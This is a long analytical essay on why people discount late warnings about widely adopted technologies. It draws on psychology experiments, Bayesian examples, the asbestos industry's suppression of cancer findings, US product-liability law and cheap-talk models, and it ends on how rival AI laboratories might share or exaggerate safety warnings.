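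This argument shows only that people could deceive themselves without suffering much for it. Wanting good news to be true isn't enough to make them do so. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports experiments with more than 1,500 people on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where almost everybody would prefer the happier answer. Participants did not trust good news more than bad. Earlier experiments had found biased reasoning about politics and about people's own abilities, so the bias may appear only when a warning threatens someone's convictions or self-image. A parent who gave the product to a child may therefore be more prone to it than the owner of an ordinary heater.

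### Solution aversion

The best-known evidence that a proposed remedy can affect belief in a problem comes from politics. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of Americans' scepticism about environmental science and crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a policy to address it. According to Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), only 22 per cent of Republicans expected a rise at least that large when the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to the Democrats' answers.

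Liberals reacted similarly on gun policy. Supporters of gun control thought violent crime was less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Troy Campbell, then a doctoral student at Duke, explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

A jump from 22 to 55 per cent is large, but motivated disbelief is only one explanation for it. A reader who sees a forecast beside a call for regulation may conclude that the writer belongs to the other political side, and so trust the forecast less. That distrust of the writer would be fairly reasonable if the reader thinks that side exaggerates. The remedy also offended people's principles, which is different from having to pay for a new heater.

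A later experiment on the pandemic gave weaker results. In *Not My Pandemic*, 438 Americans watched a one-minute video in September 2020 that praised either strict government measures or market competition. Both videos ended with the same expert forecasts of US deaths by the end of the year: 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own forecasts, which were about the same on average after either video. Conservatives forecast more deaths after the market video than after the government one, but only if people followed the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets showed the same difference, but only if people did not follow them. The predicted effect therefore appeared in two of four tests. Liberals' forecasts did not depend on the video, though they were less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines after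 the market video.

Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) looked for motivated reasoning in another way in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*. If people use their intelligence to defend the conclusions they want, better reasoners should disagree more across party lines than worse reasoners do. They surveyed 1,339 Americans, 644 Canadians and 1,283 Britons in March and December 2020, and found some sign of this pattern among Americans in December but none in March. In all three countries, and across party lines, better reasoners held fewer false beliefs about the virus. Political identity was clearly correlated with beliefs about the danger, but much of that correlation could have come from what each side's leaders and media were telling people.

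Neither study measured what happens when the remedy is a hardship for the person who must adopt it. The Scientific American opinion piece *Why Some People Resist Advice on How to Behave in the Pandemic* extends solution aversion to such cases. It contrasts an academic couple in a well-stocked cabin with poor, elderly and young people for whom social distancing was miserable. That hardship resembles dependence on a technology much more than a dislike of regulation does, but the piece is an argument without measurements.

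### Getting used to what exists

People may also defend a technology just because it is already there. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people choose an option more often when it is described as the current one. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the 1988 scenarios with two groups of Americans, one of 311 and one of 316. The bias appeared again in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs, but hardly at all in a choice of car colour.

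People can prefer an existing option without having any opinion about its dangers. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) came closer to testing opinions. They told participants about aerogel, a real but little-known ultralight material, and said that it was now widely used. Some read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after. The first group rated its impact on society slightly more favourably, by 0.25 standard deviations, although hardly any participants had experience with it.

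Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, repeated the experiment with 396 Americans and found a difference of 0.10, which chance could easily produce. The original effect of 0.25 may still be real, because Wu's data are compatible with values from about −0.10 to 0.30. The two samples were nearly the same size, so a fair guess at the true effect is the average of the two results, about 0.17. An effect that small could not explain why people dismiss a serious warning. The question also asked about impact in general, so a higher rating could mean that people saw more benefits and just as much danger.

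In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) studied how attitudes shift when an expected change takes effect. Laurin had already found that people make the best of situations they feel stuck with, and suspected that a policy feels more inescapable once it is in force. In San Francisco, Laurin used Facebook advertisements to recruit people for a survey about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more favourable to it than those who had answered on the Tuesday before. In a preregistered study, Americans reported their attitudes to Donald Trump's presidency twice before the 2017 inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes improved, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought Trump performed badly at the ceremony.

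Lock-in is close to being stuck with something, so these results make it plausible that users of a locked-in technology play down its faults. But Laurin measured attitudes to policies and a president, and no participant in these studies had to judge how likely a danger was.

The same habit works in favour of safety rules. *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, a systematic review, finds that acceptance of intrusive policies starts low and rises over time. How far opinion moves depends on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling, while the court's decision on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people come round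 to a restriction when it is certain to happen and resist it when it might not. The remedy that comes with a late warning has usually only been proposed, so resistance to it should be at its strongest. Polls taken then probably overstate how much people would object to the remedy once they were living with it.

One traditional explanation for such changes of attitude is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. In the classic experiments, people who freely agreed to argue for something they opposed later opposed it less, supposedly to reduce that discomfort. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes how 39 laboratories repeated a 1983 version of the experiment with 4,898 participants. Writing an essay against their own view changed participants'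 attitudes, but the change was just as large when they had little choice about writing it. The theory predicts a larger change when people feel free to refuse. Replying to critics in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) said that the result raised substantial concerns about the reliability of this type of experiment. It is therefore not settled that discomfort drives people to change their beliefs, though Laurin's field results do not depend on that explanation.

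### Smokers who believe the warning

Smoking suggests that dependence on a product does not reliably reduce belief in its hazards. Nicotine creates about as strong a dependence as any consumer product, yet many people who continue to smoke say that smoking kills and wish they could stop. In one of the studies that Conzola reviewed, smokers and non-smokers found cigarette warnings equally believable.

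That result counts against the premise more than it may seem to. People who take the warnings most seriously are more likely to quit or never start, so the remaining smokers should be somewhat more sceptical than others even if none of them is deceiving themselves. Dependence kept them from acting on the warnings, but they still largely believed them.

Smoking may be unusually hard to deceive oneself about, because the evidence is overwhelming and familiar. Smokers have more room for self-deception on questions that only they can answer. A smoker can accept that smoking kills and still think their own risk is low because they smoke less than others or plan to stop in time.

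The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes Laurin's Ontario study, in which smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios took effect. Smokers who answered again after the ban began gave lower figures for the prohibited places than they had the first time, while those who answered again just before it began did not change their figures. Laurin interprets this as smokers playing down how much the law affected them, though some may have misremembered after a few days of obeying it. Either way, the answers that changed were about the smokers' own habits, and the study did not cover whether they thought smoking was dangerous.

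### What would show motivated disbelief

The arrival of a cheap substitute is the clearest test of why people keep using a hazardous technology. If only switching costs hold them back, many will switch, but their belief in the hazard will not change. If motivated disbelief also holds them back, belief should rise as soon as the substitute is available, even though nobody has learned anything new about the hazard.

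Real markets seldom provide such a clean comparison. The seller of a substitute has a good reason to advertise the dangers of the old product. A manufacturer that owns the substitute may stop funding efforts to cast doubt on those dangers, which may have happened with CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases whose makers also developed replacements. People who have already switched may exaggerate the old danger to justify the change, just as they might once have played it down. A rise in belief after a substitute appears could therefore have several causes.

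An experiment could rule out most other explanations for why people who depend on a technology doubt warnings about it. Researchers would give owners of a product the same warning, then draw lots in front of them for free replacements. Because the draw is visibly random, owners can't infer anything about the danger from winning. The researchers would measure belief after the draw but before anyone replaced the product. If winners then thought the hazard more likely than losers did, the cost of acting would be affecting belief. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or about 1,600 for an effect of 0.10.

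To measure what people believe, researchers often pay them for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to be honest. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that this can fail when people have a stake in the outcome, which is where researchers look for motivated beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a product has damaged her health, and money would be worth twice as much to her if she is well as if she is ill. She does best by reporting a 33 per cent chance of damage, because this raises her payment if she is well, when the money is more useful to her. A researcher would take her answer for wishful thinking, although her actual belief matches the evidence. If people are not paid for accuracy, they lose nothing by giving the answer that suits their politics or habits.

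Asking people what they would advise somebody else to do avoids some of this problem, because only those who already depend on a product face the difficulty of giving it up. A smoker who tells her children never to start evidently believes the warning, even if she keeps smoking. If the owners of a suspect heater tell a friend who is about to buy one not to worry, they probably do not believe the warning.

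## Earlier silence as evidence that there is no danger

People who doubt a late warning often say that if the technology were dangerous, somebody would have told them years ago. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). The reasoning is often sound. A baseball fan who has read nothing about the New York Yankees moving their stadium to Connecticut can safely conclude that it has not moved, because reporters follow the team closely and the fan reads the sports pages. Goldberg calls such beliefs coverage-supported. They are justified only if some source covers the subject, reliably finds out and reports what happens, and has had enough time to do so, and if its reports would reach the person who holds the belief.

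Earlier silence suggests that there is no danger only if somebody was looking for the danger, would have found it and spoken about it, and would have reached the people at risk. A columnist in the Illinois Times describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Researchers had measured the fall, but the news had given it little coverage.

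### One weak link

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In Bayesian terms, silence is evidence against a danger if a real danger would have made a warning more likely, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the warning would have been.

Take again the user who starts with a 10 per cent belief in the danger and hears a warning with a likelihood ratio of nine. Suppose that if the danger is real, each of the four conditions has a 95 per cent chance of holding. The chance that an earlier warning would have reached the user is then 0.95 to the power of four, or 81 per cent, which leaves a 19 per cent chance of silence. If there is no danger, assume that silence is certain. Years of silence then cut the user's belief from 10 to 2 per cent, and the new warning raises it only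 to 16 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would have reached without the silence.

| Chance that each condition holds | Chance of an earlier warning if the danger is real | Belief after the silence | Belief after the new warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all four | 81% | 2.0% | 16% |
| 80% for all four | 41% | 6.2% | 37% |
| 60% for all four | 13% | 8.8% | 47% |
| 95% for three, 5% for one | 4% | 9.6% | 49% |

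If any one of the four conditions is weak, earlier silence provides almost no evidence that a product is safe, even if the other three are strong. Thousands of scientists may study a product with the best instruments, and every newspaper may be willing to report their findings, but their silence means little if their contracts forbid them to publish. Four mediocre conditions weaken the evidence almost as much as one failed condition.

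A warner can therefore become much more credible by explaining why nobody spoke earlier. If a user learns that no instrument could have detected the hazard until last year, their belief in it rises from 16 per cent (the top row of the table) to 49 per cent (the bottom row), without any new evidence about the hazard itself. Without the explanation, the warner would need evidence about five times as strong to produce the same rise.

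Users can also count the same evidence twice. If doctors would have noticed the danger only by treating injured users, then ten years without reports and ten years without injuries are largely the same evidence. Someone already reassured by the lack of injuries should not be much more reassured by the lack of reports.

### "Why did you not say so before?"

Listeners also ask why the person now warning them did not speak sooner. The answer mainly affects how much they trust that person, though it can change their belief in the hazard too.

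A warner who was silent earlier may have new evidence, and listeners can often check when it was discovered. People who warned publicly before a technology spread, as some heads of AI companies did, have no earlier silence to explain.

Some people who warn late knew of the danger earlier but were afraid of losing their jobs or had signed a contract that forbade them to speak. Listeners may reasonably trust them a little less for having kept quiet. But their explanation should also make listeners more inclined to believe the hazard is real. Colleagues with the same employer and contract had the same reasons for silence, so the silence of a whole laboratory is much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

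Earlier silence is harder to interpret when the warner's interests have changed. A former employee may now work for a competitor or be suing the old firm, and money may explain both the earlier silence and the later warning. In that case, neither is strong evidence by itself, and listeners need evidence they can check without relying on the warner.

### Asbestos

Builders and shipyards widely used asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral, as insulation. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, usually many years later. By the 1960s and 1970s, the United States was consuming more than 700,000 tons a year (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017, *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*). A worker then might well have assumed that someone would have said so if the dust were deadly.

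Researchers had in fact reported the danger of asbestos. As Lemen and Landrigan recount, an American radiology journal described X-ray changes in 15 exposed people in 1918, and insurers in the United States and Canada soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 *The Lancet* published a study of textile workers which concluded that asbestosis, the scarring disease asbestos causes, was preventable, and Britain regulated the dust the next year. But these findings did not reach most of the people breathing it.

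Some manufacturers preferred silence about the hazards. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, who ran the asbestos firm Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its larger rival Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The letter is among the evidence in the Fifth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (1985). Simpson had also asked the trade magazine *Asbestos* to print nothing about the hazards of the dust, and praised it for not reprinting English articles about them. James Jackson, who brought the case, worked in a Mississippi shipyard from 1953 to 1971, in dust he compared to snow, and testified that nobody ever warned him.

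Researchers often studied asbestos workers too early to find the harm. In 1938 the US Public Health Service proposed a limit of five million dust particles per cubic foot of air. Only 66 of the workers it had studied, or 12 per cent, had been in the industry for more than ten years, and three had developed asbestosis at levels below the limit. The researchers called the limit tentative, but it remained the standard recommendation for about thirty years. A wartime study of naval shipyards found few cases and called covering ships with asbestos "a relatively safe operation". The Fifth Circuit noted in *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1984) that most of the men in the study had been exposed for less than ten years. The study's researchers had cautioned that longer exposure would have produced considerably more disease.

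Asbestos companies had a say in what scientists could publish about cancer. In 1936 nine of them agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Under the agreement, quoted in the Illinois Appellate Court's *Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C* (2011), the sponsors owned the results and had to approve any manuscript before publication. In 1943 the laboratory's director, LeRoy Gardner, told the sponsors that 8 of 11 mice (73 per cent) that had breathed long asbestos fibres for 15 to 24 months had malignant lung tumours. Among 143 mice that had breathed other dusts for as long or longer, the rate was 18.8 per cent.

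Gardner called the tumours in his asbestos-exposed mice "suggestive but not conclusive". The mice seemed to belong to an unusually susceptible strain, and he had no unexposed mice of that strain for comparison. He advised leaving cancer out of the report until he could do a proper experiment, and asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000 to test three groups of 500 mice. Its committee refused in 1944 because it thought that tumours in 11 mice, without a control group, meant nothing. Gardner died in 1946 without doing the experiment.

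The laboratory's report of September 1948 mentioned the tumours and promised a supplement on whether they were malignant. At a lunch in November, the sponsors decided unanimously to insist that the laboratory remove every reference to cancer and tumours. One sponsor had already written, in Keasbey & Mattison's *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), that the whole paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour) "should be deleted". The paper published in 1951 did not mention the tumours, and the court found no sign that anyone wrote the supplement.

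The sponsors had a respectable argument for the deletion, since they gave the same reasons Gardner had given. A pathologist who helped write the report later testified that leaving cancer out was the right scientific decision. But doubts about 11 mice do not explain why the sponsors also recalled every copy of the draft. They thought it "most unwise" to leave any in circulation if the final version was different. Regardless of what the mouse results proved, the contract made the laboratory's silence worthless as evidence, because outsiders would have heard nothing whether the result was good or bad.

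In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995), Gerrit Schepers, a pathologist from South Africa, recalls a 1949 visit on which he found slides of mice with malignant tumours and a file on 11 Quebec asbestos workers with lung cancer or mesothelioma. When he mentioned these to the medical directors of two Quebec asbestos firms, they were astonished. They were responsible only for current employees, and they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 workers. The mining association's lawyer had been collecting the cases of men who fell ill after they retired. The doctors were honestly reporting what they saw, but they would not have found a disease that began after workers left the payroll.

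The laboratory's new director rebuked Schepers for talking about the cancers. From then on, he writes, he kept quiet about them in the United States, although he had already reported them to the South African government. He was recalling these events more than forty years later, and his account conflicts with the 1948 report on one point. He says Gardner's handwritten notes confirm that the mice had cancer, but according to the report, Gardner called the tumours benign in his notes.

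Doctors in Britain and the United States also reported lung cancers in asbestos workers from the mid-1930s. In 1947, according to Schepers, Britain's chief inspector of factories reported cancers of the lung or its lining in 13.2 per cent of people with asbestosis, ten times the rate among people with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. The 1952 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* listed asbestos dust as a cause of cancer. *The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) concludes that the industry and many of its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed information about the cancer risk, which delayed warnings to workers. The published reports suggest that the suppression was incomplete, but it could still keep shipyard workers uninformed because few of them read medical journals.

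In 1964 the New York physician Irving Selikoff and colleagues published *Asbestos exposure and neoplasia*, which avoided most of these weaknesses. They traced 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943 to the end of 1962, so nearly everyone had at least twenty years to fall ill. They found the men through their union, so they also kept track of those who had retired or died. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with an expected 6.6. Four had died of mesothelioma, which is normally extremely rare.

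This warning came after asbestos was already widely used, and for some of the firms it also came later than the evidence warranted. Johns-Manville began putting warning labels on its products in 1964, in response to Selikoff's early results, and Raybestos-Manhattan began labeling its asbestos cloth in 1972. The labels reached only some of those at risk. Jackson could not recall ever seeing the packaging. When Johns-Manville told its customer Bendix, a brake manufacturer, in 1968 that a label was coming, a Bendix manager asked the company's medical director for comments to use "in rebuttal" if employees asked questions. Cigarette makers, by contrast, paid to cast doubt on warnings that smokers had already heard.

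### The duty to warn after a sale

American courts have long held sellers responsible for failing to warn of dangers that they knew about, or should have known about, when they sold a product. It is harder to say what sellers owe existing owners when they discover a danger after the sale. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, addressed this question in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in 1998. *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), by Wilson Elser, a law firm that defends manufacturers, summarises section 10 as requiring a warning when the seller knows of a substantial risk of harm, the users would otherwise be unaware of it, the seller can identify and reach them, and the risk is large enough to justify the burden of warning them. Section 10 also covers risks that the seller reasonably should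 have known about.

A restatement is not itself law, but many states have adopted some form of the duty to warn after a sale. According to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's highest court held that what a manufacturer learns after a sale can oblige it to take reasonable steps to notify buyers. The law firm commentary on JD Supra argues that Arkansas judges liability as of the time of sale and has no such duty.

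Manufacturers dislike the duty to warn customers after a sale partly because it has no end date. Ross (2003) reports in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* that the two professors who drafted the Restatement called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". In a Pennsylvania case described in an opinion by Judge Lally-Green, the injured party wanted to hold a manufacturer responsible for not telling the owner of a refrigeration system built in 1964 about a safety improvement that became available some twenty years later.

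Where courts enforce the duty to warn, a manufacturer's silence becomes slightly better evidence of safety, because keeping quiet about a known danger is riskier for the firm. But the duty applies only to sellers, and it gives no protection to a scientist such as Schepers.

### Using a warning against the warner

A manufacturer that issues a late warning may fear that an injured customer will use the warning in court as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs US federal trials, is meant to reduce that fear. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses* counts warnings issued after an accident among these measures. The injured person can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing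 that a precaution was feasible if the manufacturer denies it.

The textbook *Understanding Evidence* gives two reasons for the rule against using later safety measures to prove earlier fault. The more important is to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. The other is that such measures are weak evidence of fault, since a careful owner may make a repair just to protect people. The English judge Baron Bramwell made a more general version of this second point when he said that the world gets wiser as it gets older, but that does not mean it was foolish before. People who treat every late warning as proof that the warner had been hiding something make the same mistake.

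The protection is incomplete. The rule does not cover warnings issued before the injury, and it can be hard to say when the injury happened if the disease takes decades to develop. Johns-Manville's 1964 labels came eleven years after Jackson started at the shipyard and fourteen years before his diagnosis. Many courts also allow injured people to use the internal tests and memos that led to a warning. Texas's version of the rule, reproduced in Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a buyer is admissible to prove the defect. A Texas firm that warns its customers of a defect by letter therefore gives them evidence against it.

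### Whether silence still pays

Suppose a firm discovers that its product is injuring people, and that it would owe $100 million for the injuries it has already caused if the danger became public. If it warns its customers, it pays that sum and nobody else gets hurt. If it says nothing, the product causes another $100 million worth of injuries, and the danger may become public anyway.

If an exposed firm must compensate all the injured, exposure costs it 200 million, and silence is cheaper as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. Punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct, raise the cost of exposure. The jury in Jackson's case awarded 391,500 dollars in compensation and 625,000 in punitive damages, although the punitive award was still under appeal years later. At the same ratio, exposure would cost the firm about 519 million, and silence would be cheaper only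 if the chance of exposure was below about 19 per cent.

If keeping the warning out of evidence under Rule 407 defeats half of the claims for earlier injuries, the firm pays 50 million for warning, and the probability of exposure above which warning is cheaper than silence falls to about 10 per cent. The post-sale duty to warn makes silence more expensive, because without it the firm might owe nothing for injuries after the discovery. Exposure would then cost the same 100 million as a warning, and without punitive damages silence would be cheaper unless exposure was certain.

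The law has reduced the reward for silence, but has not removed it where a danger is slow to appear and hard to trace to a product. The managers who choose silence may also have left or died before anyone pays damages. Simpson died in 1953, 25 years before Jackson sued his company.

Liability is weakest against firms that never look for a danger. Courts expect manufacturers to keep up with the science on their products, but an injured worker will struggle to show what a study nobody did would have found. The Illinois court noted that Bendix spent $20 million on a machine to test how well its brakes stopped a car, but nothing on studying the health effects of asbestos.

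## What a warner stands to gain or lose

The asbestos manufacturers who kept quiet about cancer had money at stake, and so would a rival who raised the alarm to sell a substitute. People who cannot check the evidence themselves therefore ask who benefits from a warning. The answer affects how honest the warner seems, and it can make the same warning ten times stronger or weaker as evidence. Working out who benefits becomes harder once a technology is in wide use.

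### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented people with arguments about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, attributed either to a public official or to a criminal. A criminal who argued for weaker law enforcement convinced hardly anybody. As Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. He did about as well as the official.

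The usual explanation is that listeners look for the reason behind a statement. When a criminal asks for weaker courts, self-interest fully explains the request, so it is no evidence about the courts. Self-interest cannot explain why he would ask for stronger courts, so listeners conclude that he probably means it. But a criminal also knows better than most people how easy it is to escape punishment, so he may have persuaded them partly because of his expertise.

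In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two suspicions listeners can have about a speaker. Knowledge bias is the suspicion that the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view of the facts. Reporting bias is the suspicion that the speaker knows the facts but will not report them frankly, perhaps to please an audience. In their experiment, a politician attacked a company for polluting a river. People found the speech more persuasive when they thought the politician had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when they thought he had ties to environmentalists or was addressing them.

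A warner may be suspected of being mistaken or of misreporting what they know, and each suspicion calls for a different answer. A toxicologist who has spent a career on pesticides may honestly overestimate their danger, and needs colleagues from other fields to confirm the finding. A campaigner whose donors expect alarm may exaggerate a risk they know is small, and needs to publish the data. Both suspicions make people less likely to believe in the hazard, but only the second, reporting bias, is a reason to doubt the warner's honesty.

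Surveys of trust outside the laboratory fit this pattern. *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (Peters, Covello and McCallum, 1997) traced trust to how people perceive a source's knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and concern and care. It also found that defying a negative stereotype was key to improving trust. A company that people expect to be secretive should therefore gain more trust from publishing a bad test result than a university would.

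Distrust of a source may affect belief only temporarily. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first, but came to accept it as they stopped connecting it with its source. People who dismiss a warning because of who gave it may believe it more in a month, but they may also come to believe a manufacturer's denial that they first distrusted.

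### What the same warning is worth from different people

A listener can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a warner's interests should matter. Suppose the listener thinks a hazard is 10 per cent likely and hears a warning from one of three people. The first has nothing to gain or lose, and warns in 80 per cent of cases where the hazard is real and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. The second profits from alarm, and warns in 90 per cent of real cases and 60 per cent of false ones. The third, such as the manufacturer, loses by alarm, and warns in only 30 per cent of real cases and 2 per cent of false ones.

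| Warner | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 8 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Profits from alarm | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Loses by alarm | 15 | 63% | 7.4% |

A warning is most convincing when it comes from someone who loses by giving it, but that person is also the least likely to warn of a real hazard. Listeners who wait for the manufacturer to admit a danger will miss 70 per cent of real dangers. The manufacturer's silence is also poor evidence of safety, since it lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10 to 7.4 per cent. Silence from someone who profits from alarm, such as the maker of a rival product, is much better evidence and can reassure the listener almost as much as silence from a disinterested expert.

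Sumner Simpson's private letter about asbestos is stronger still, since he had no reason to invent a danger to his own product.

The profiteer's warning is weak because the rate of false alarms is high. If the profiteer gave a warning in only 20 per cent of the cases where there was no danger, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5 and the listener's belief would rise to 33 per cent. A warner who stands to gain can therefore be worth hearing if a false alarm would hurt them, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

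### How adoption makes motives harder to read

As a technology spreads, more people stand to gain or lose from warnings about it, and listeners often cannot tell whether a warning comes from one of them.

Suppose one in ten of the people in a position to give a warning profits from alarm, and the rest have no stake. A warning from a stranger then raises the listener's belief from 10 to about 38 per cent. If the technology spreads until half of them profit from alarm, the same warning raises it to only 21 per cent, because those who profit speak so often that about four in five warnings now come from them. An honest warner with unchanged evidence loses much of their influence because listeners can't tell them apart from those who profit. If that warner can show that they have no stake, belief rises from 21 to 47 per cent.

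Adoption also increases the number of people who would lose from a warning, such as the manufacturer's employees, and their warnings are the most convincing. But these people rarely give warnings, so they should make little difference to how much listeners believe a stranger's. If the possible warners are split equally among the three types, a stranger's warning raises belief to 24 per cent.

Sellers' denials are nearly worthless as evidence. If a firm would deny a danger in 95 per cent of cases where its product is safe and 90 per cent of cases where it is not, its denial lowers a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 to 9.5 per cent. A listener who hears both a competitor's alarm and the manufacturer's denial ends up at about 14 per cent, still close to the original 10. Ignoring both sides as self-interested is therefore only a small mistake, but it becomes a serious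 one if the listener also ignores data that one side has published.

Some warners stand to both gain and lose. An AI company that warns about its own models may bring regulation on itself, or may advertise how powerful they are. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that such companies have given warnings for years while their business has grown enormously. A listener who doesn't know which effect the company cares about more cannot tell whether its warning deserves a likelihood ratio of 15 or 1.5.

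The experiments on interested speakers varied who was speaking, or what people knew about the speaker, but not how widely a technology had spread. They support the view that a warning is weaker when people suspect the speaker's motives, but the claim that adoption increases that suspicion rests on reasoning like that above.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making and a listener cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. It shows how much a biased adviser can still communicate.

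In a simple version, the severity of a hazard is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The warner knows the number and the listener does not. The listener wants to choose a level of precaution that matches the severity, while the warner wants a level that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. If the listener believed every number the warner gave, the warner would report the true severity plus the bias. The listener would expect this and subtract the bias, the warner would then exaggerate further, and so on. Precise reports therefore cannot remain credible.

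A warner who wants more precaution than the listener does can still be credible by using rough categories. If severity runs from 0 to 1 and the warner wants precautions 0.1 above the severity, the warner can credibly call a hazard "mild" when its severity is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. The listener responds with the average for the category, which is 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the warner wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 the warner prefers the response to "mild", and above it the response to "serious", so the warner gains nothing by choosing the wrong word.

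| Bias | Categories the warner can credibly use |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | three: below 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, above 0.47 |
| 0.1 | two: below 0.3, above 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | none; the listener ignores every statement |

The categories are narrower at the reassuring end. With a bias of 0.05, the lowest category covers about an eighth of the range and the highest covers more than half. So when a warner who leans towards alarm says a hazard is minor, the listener learns its severity fairly precisely, but "serious" could mean anything from moderate to disastrous.

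Lock-in can create such a bias even if the warner has nothing to gain. Suppose the warner only wants precautions to match the severity of the hazard, but the users depend on the technology and want precautions 0.1 lower because precautions disrupt their lives. The gap is again 0.1, so the warner is again limited to two categories. If dependence widens the gap to 0.25, the warner cannot convey anything by words alone. The users expect exaggeration because they know the warner cares less than they do about the disruption, even though nobody in this example is greedy, dishonest or deceiving themselves.

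A warner can be more credible by doing something that would be too expensive if the warning were false, such as resigning from a well-paid job, or by providing evidence that the listener can check.

### When rival laboratories share warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* applies this problem to two competing AI laboratories. Each has its own early warning system of tests intended to detect a coming danger, and must decide whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The laboratories can fall into a trap in which both require too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then does not lead them to act together. Rivals may also suspect that a laboratory is exaggerating the risk to slow them down.

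In the model, a laboratory that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. For example, suppose a test gives an alarming result 60 per cent of the time if a danger is real and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. If a laboratory runs one test and the result is alarming, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a rival who thought the danger 10 per cent likely should now think it 25 per cent likely. If the laboratory runs five tests and shows only an alarming one, the rival's belief should rise only to 14 per cent, because at least one of five tests will be alarming 99 per cent of the time if the danger is real, but also 67 per cent of the time if it is not.

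The rival usually does not know how many tests the other laboratory ran, so it may respond the same way to a laboratory that honestly ran one test as to one that ran five. According to the model, warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This puts the leading laboratory at a disadvantage, because it may find a danger long before its competitors have a system to check it on.

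*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows that a rival will sometimes speed up even after a verified warning that it fully believes. The evidence proves that the hazard is real, but it also suggests that the laboratory issuing the warning has made progress, since advanced projects are more likely to turn up dangerous capabilities. News of the hazard makes rushing riskier for the rival, while news of the progress makes it more profitable.

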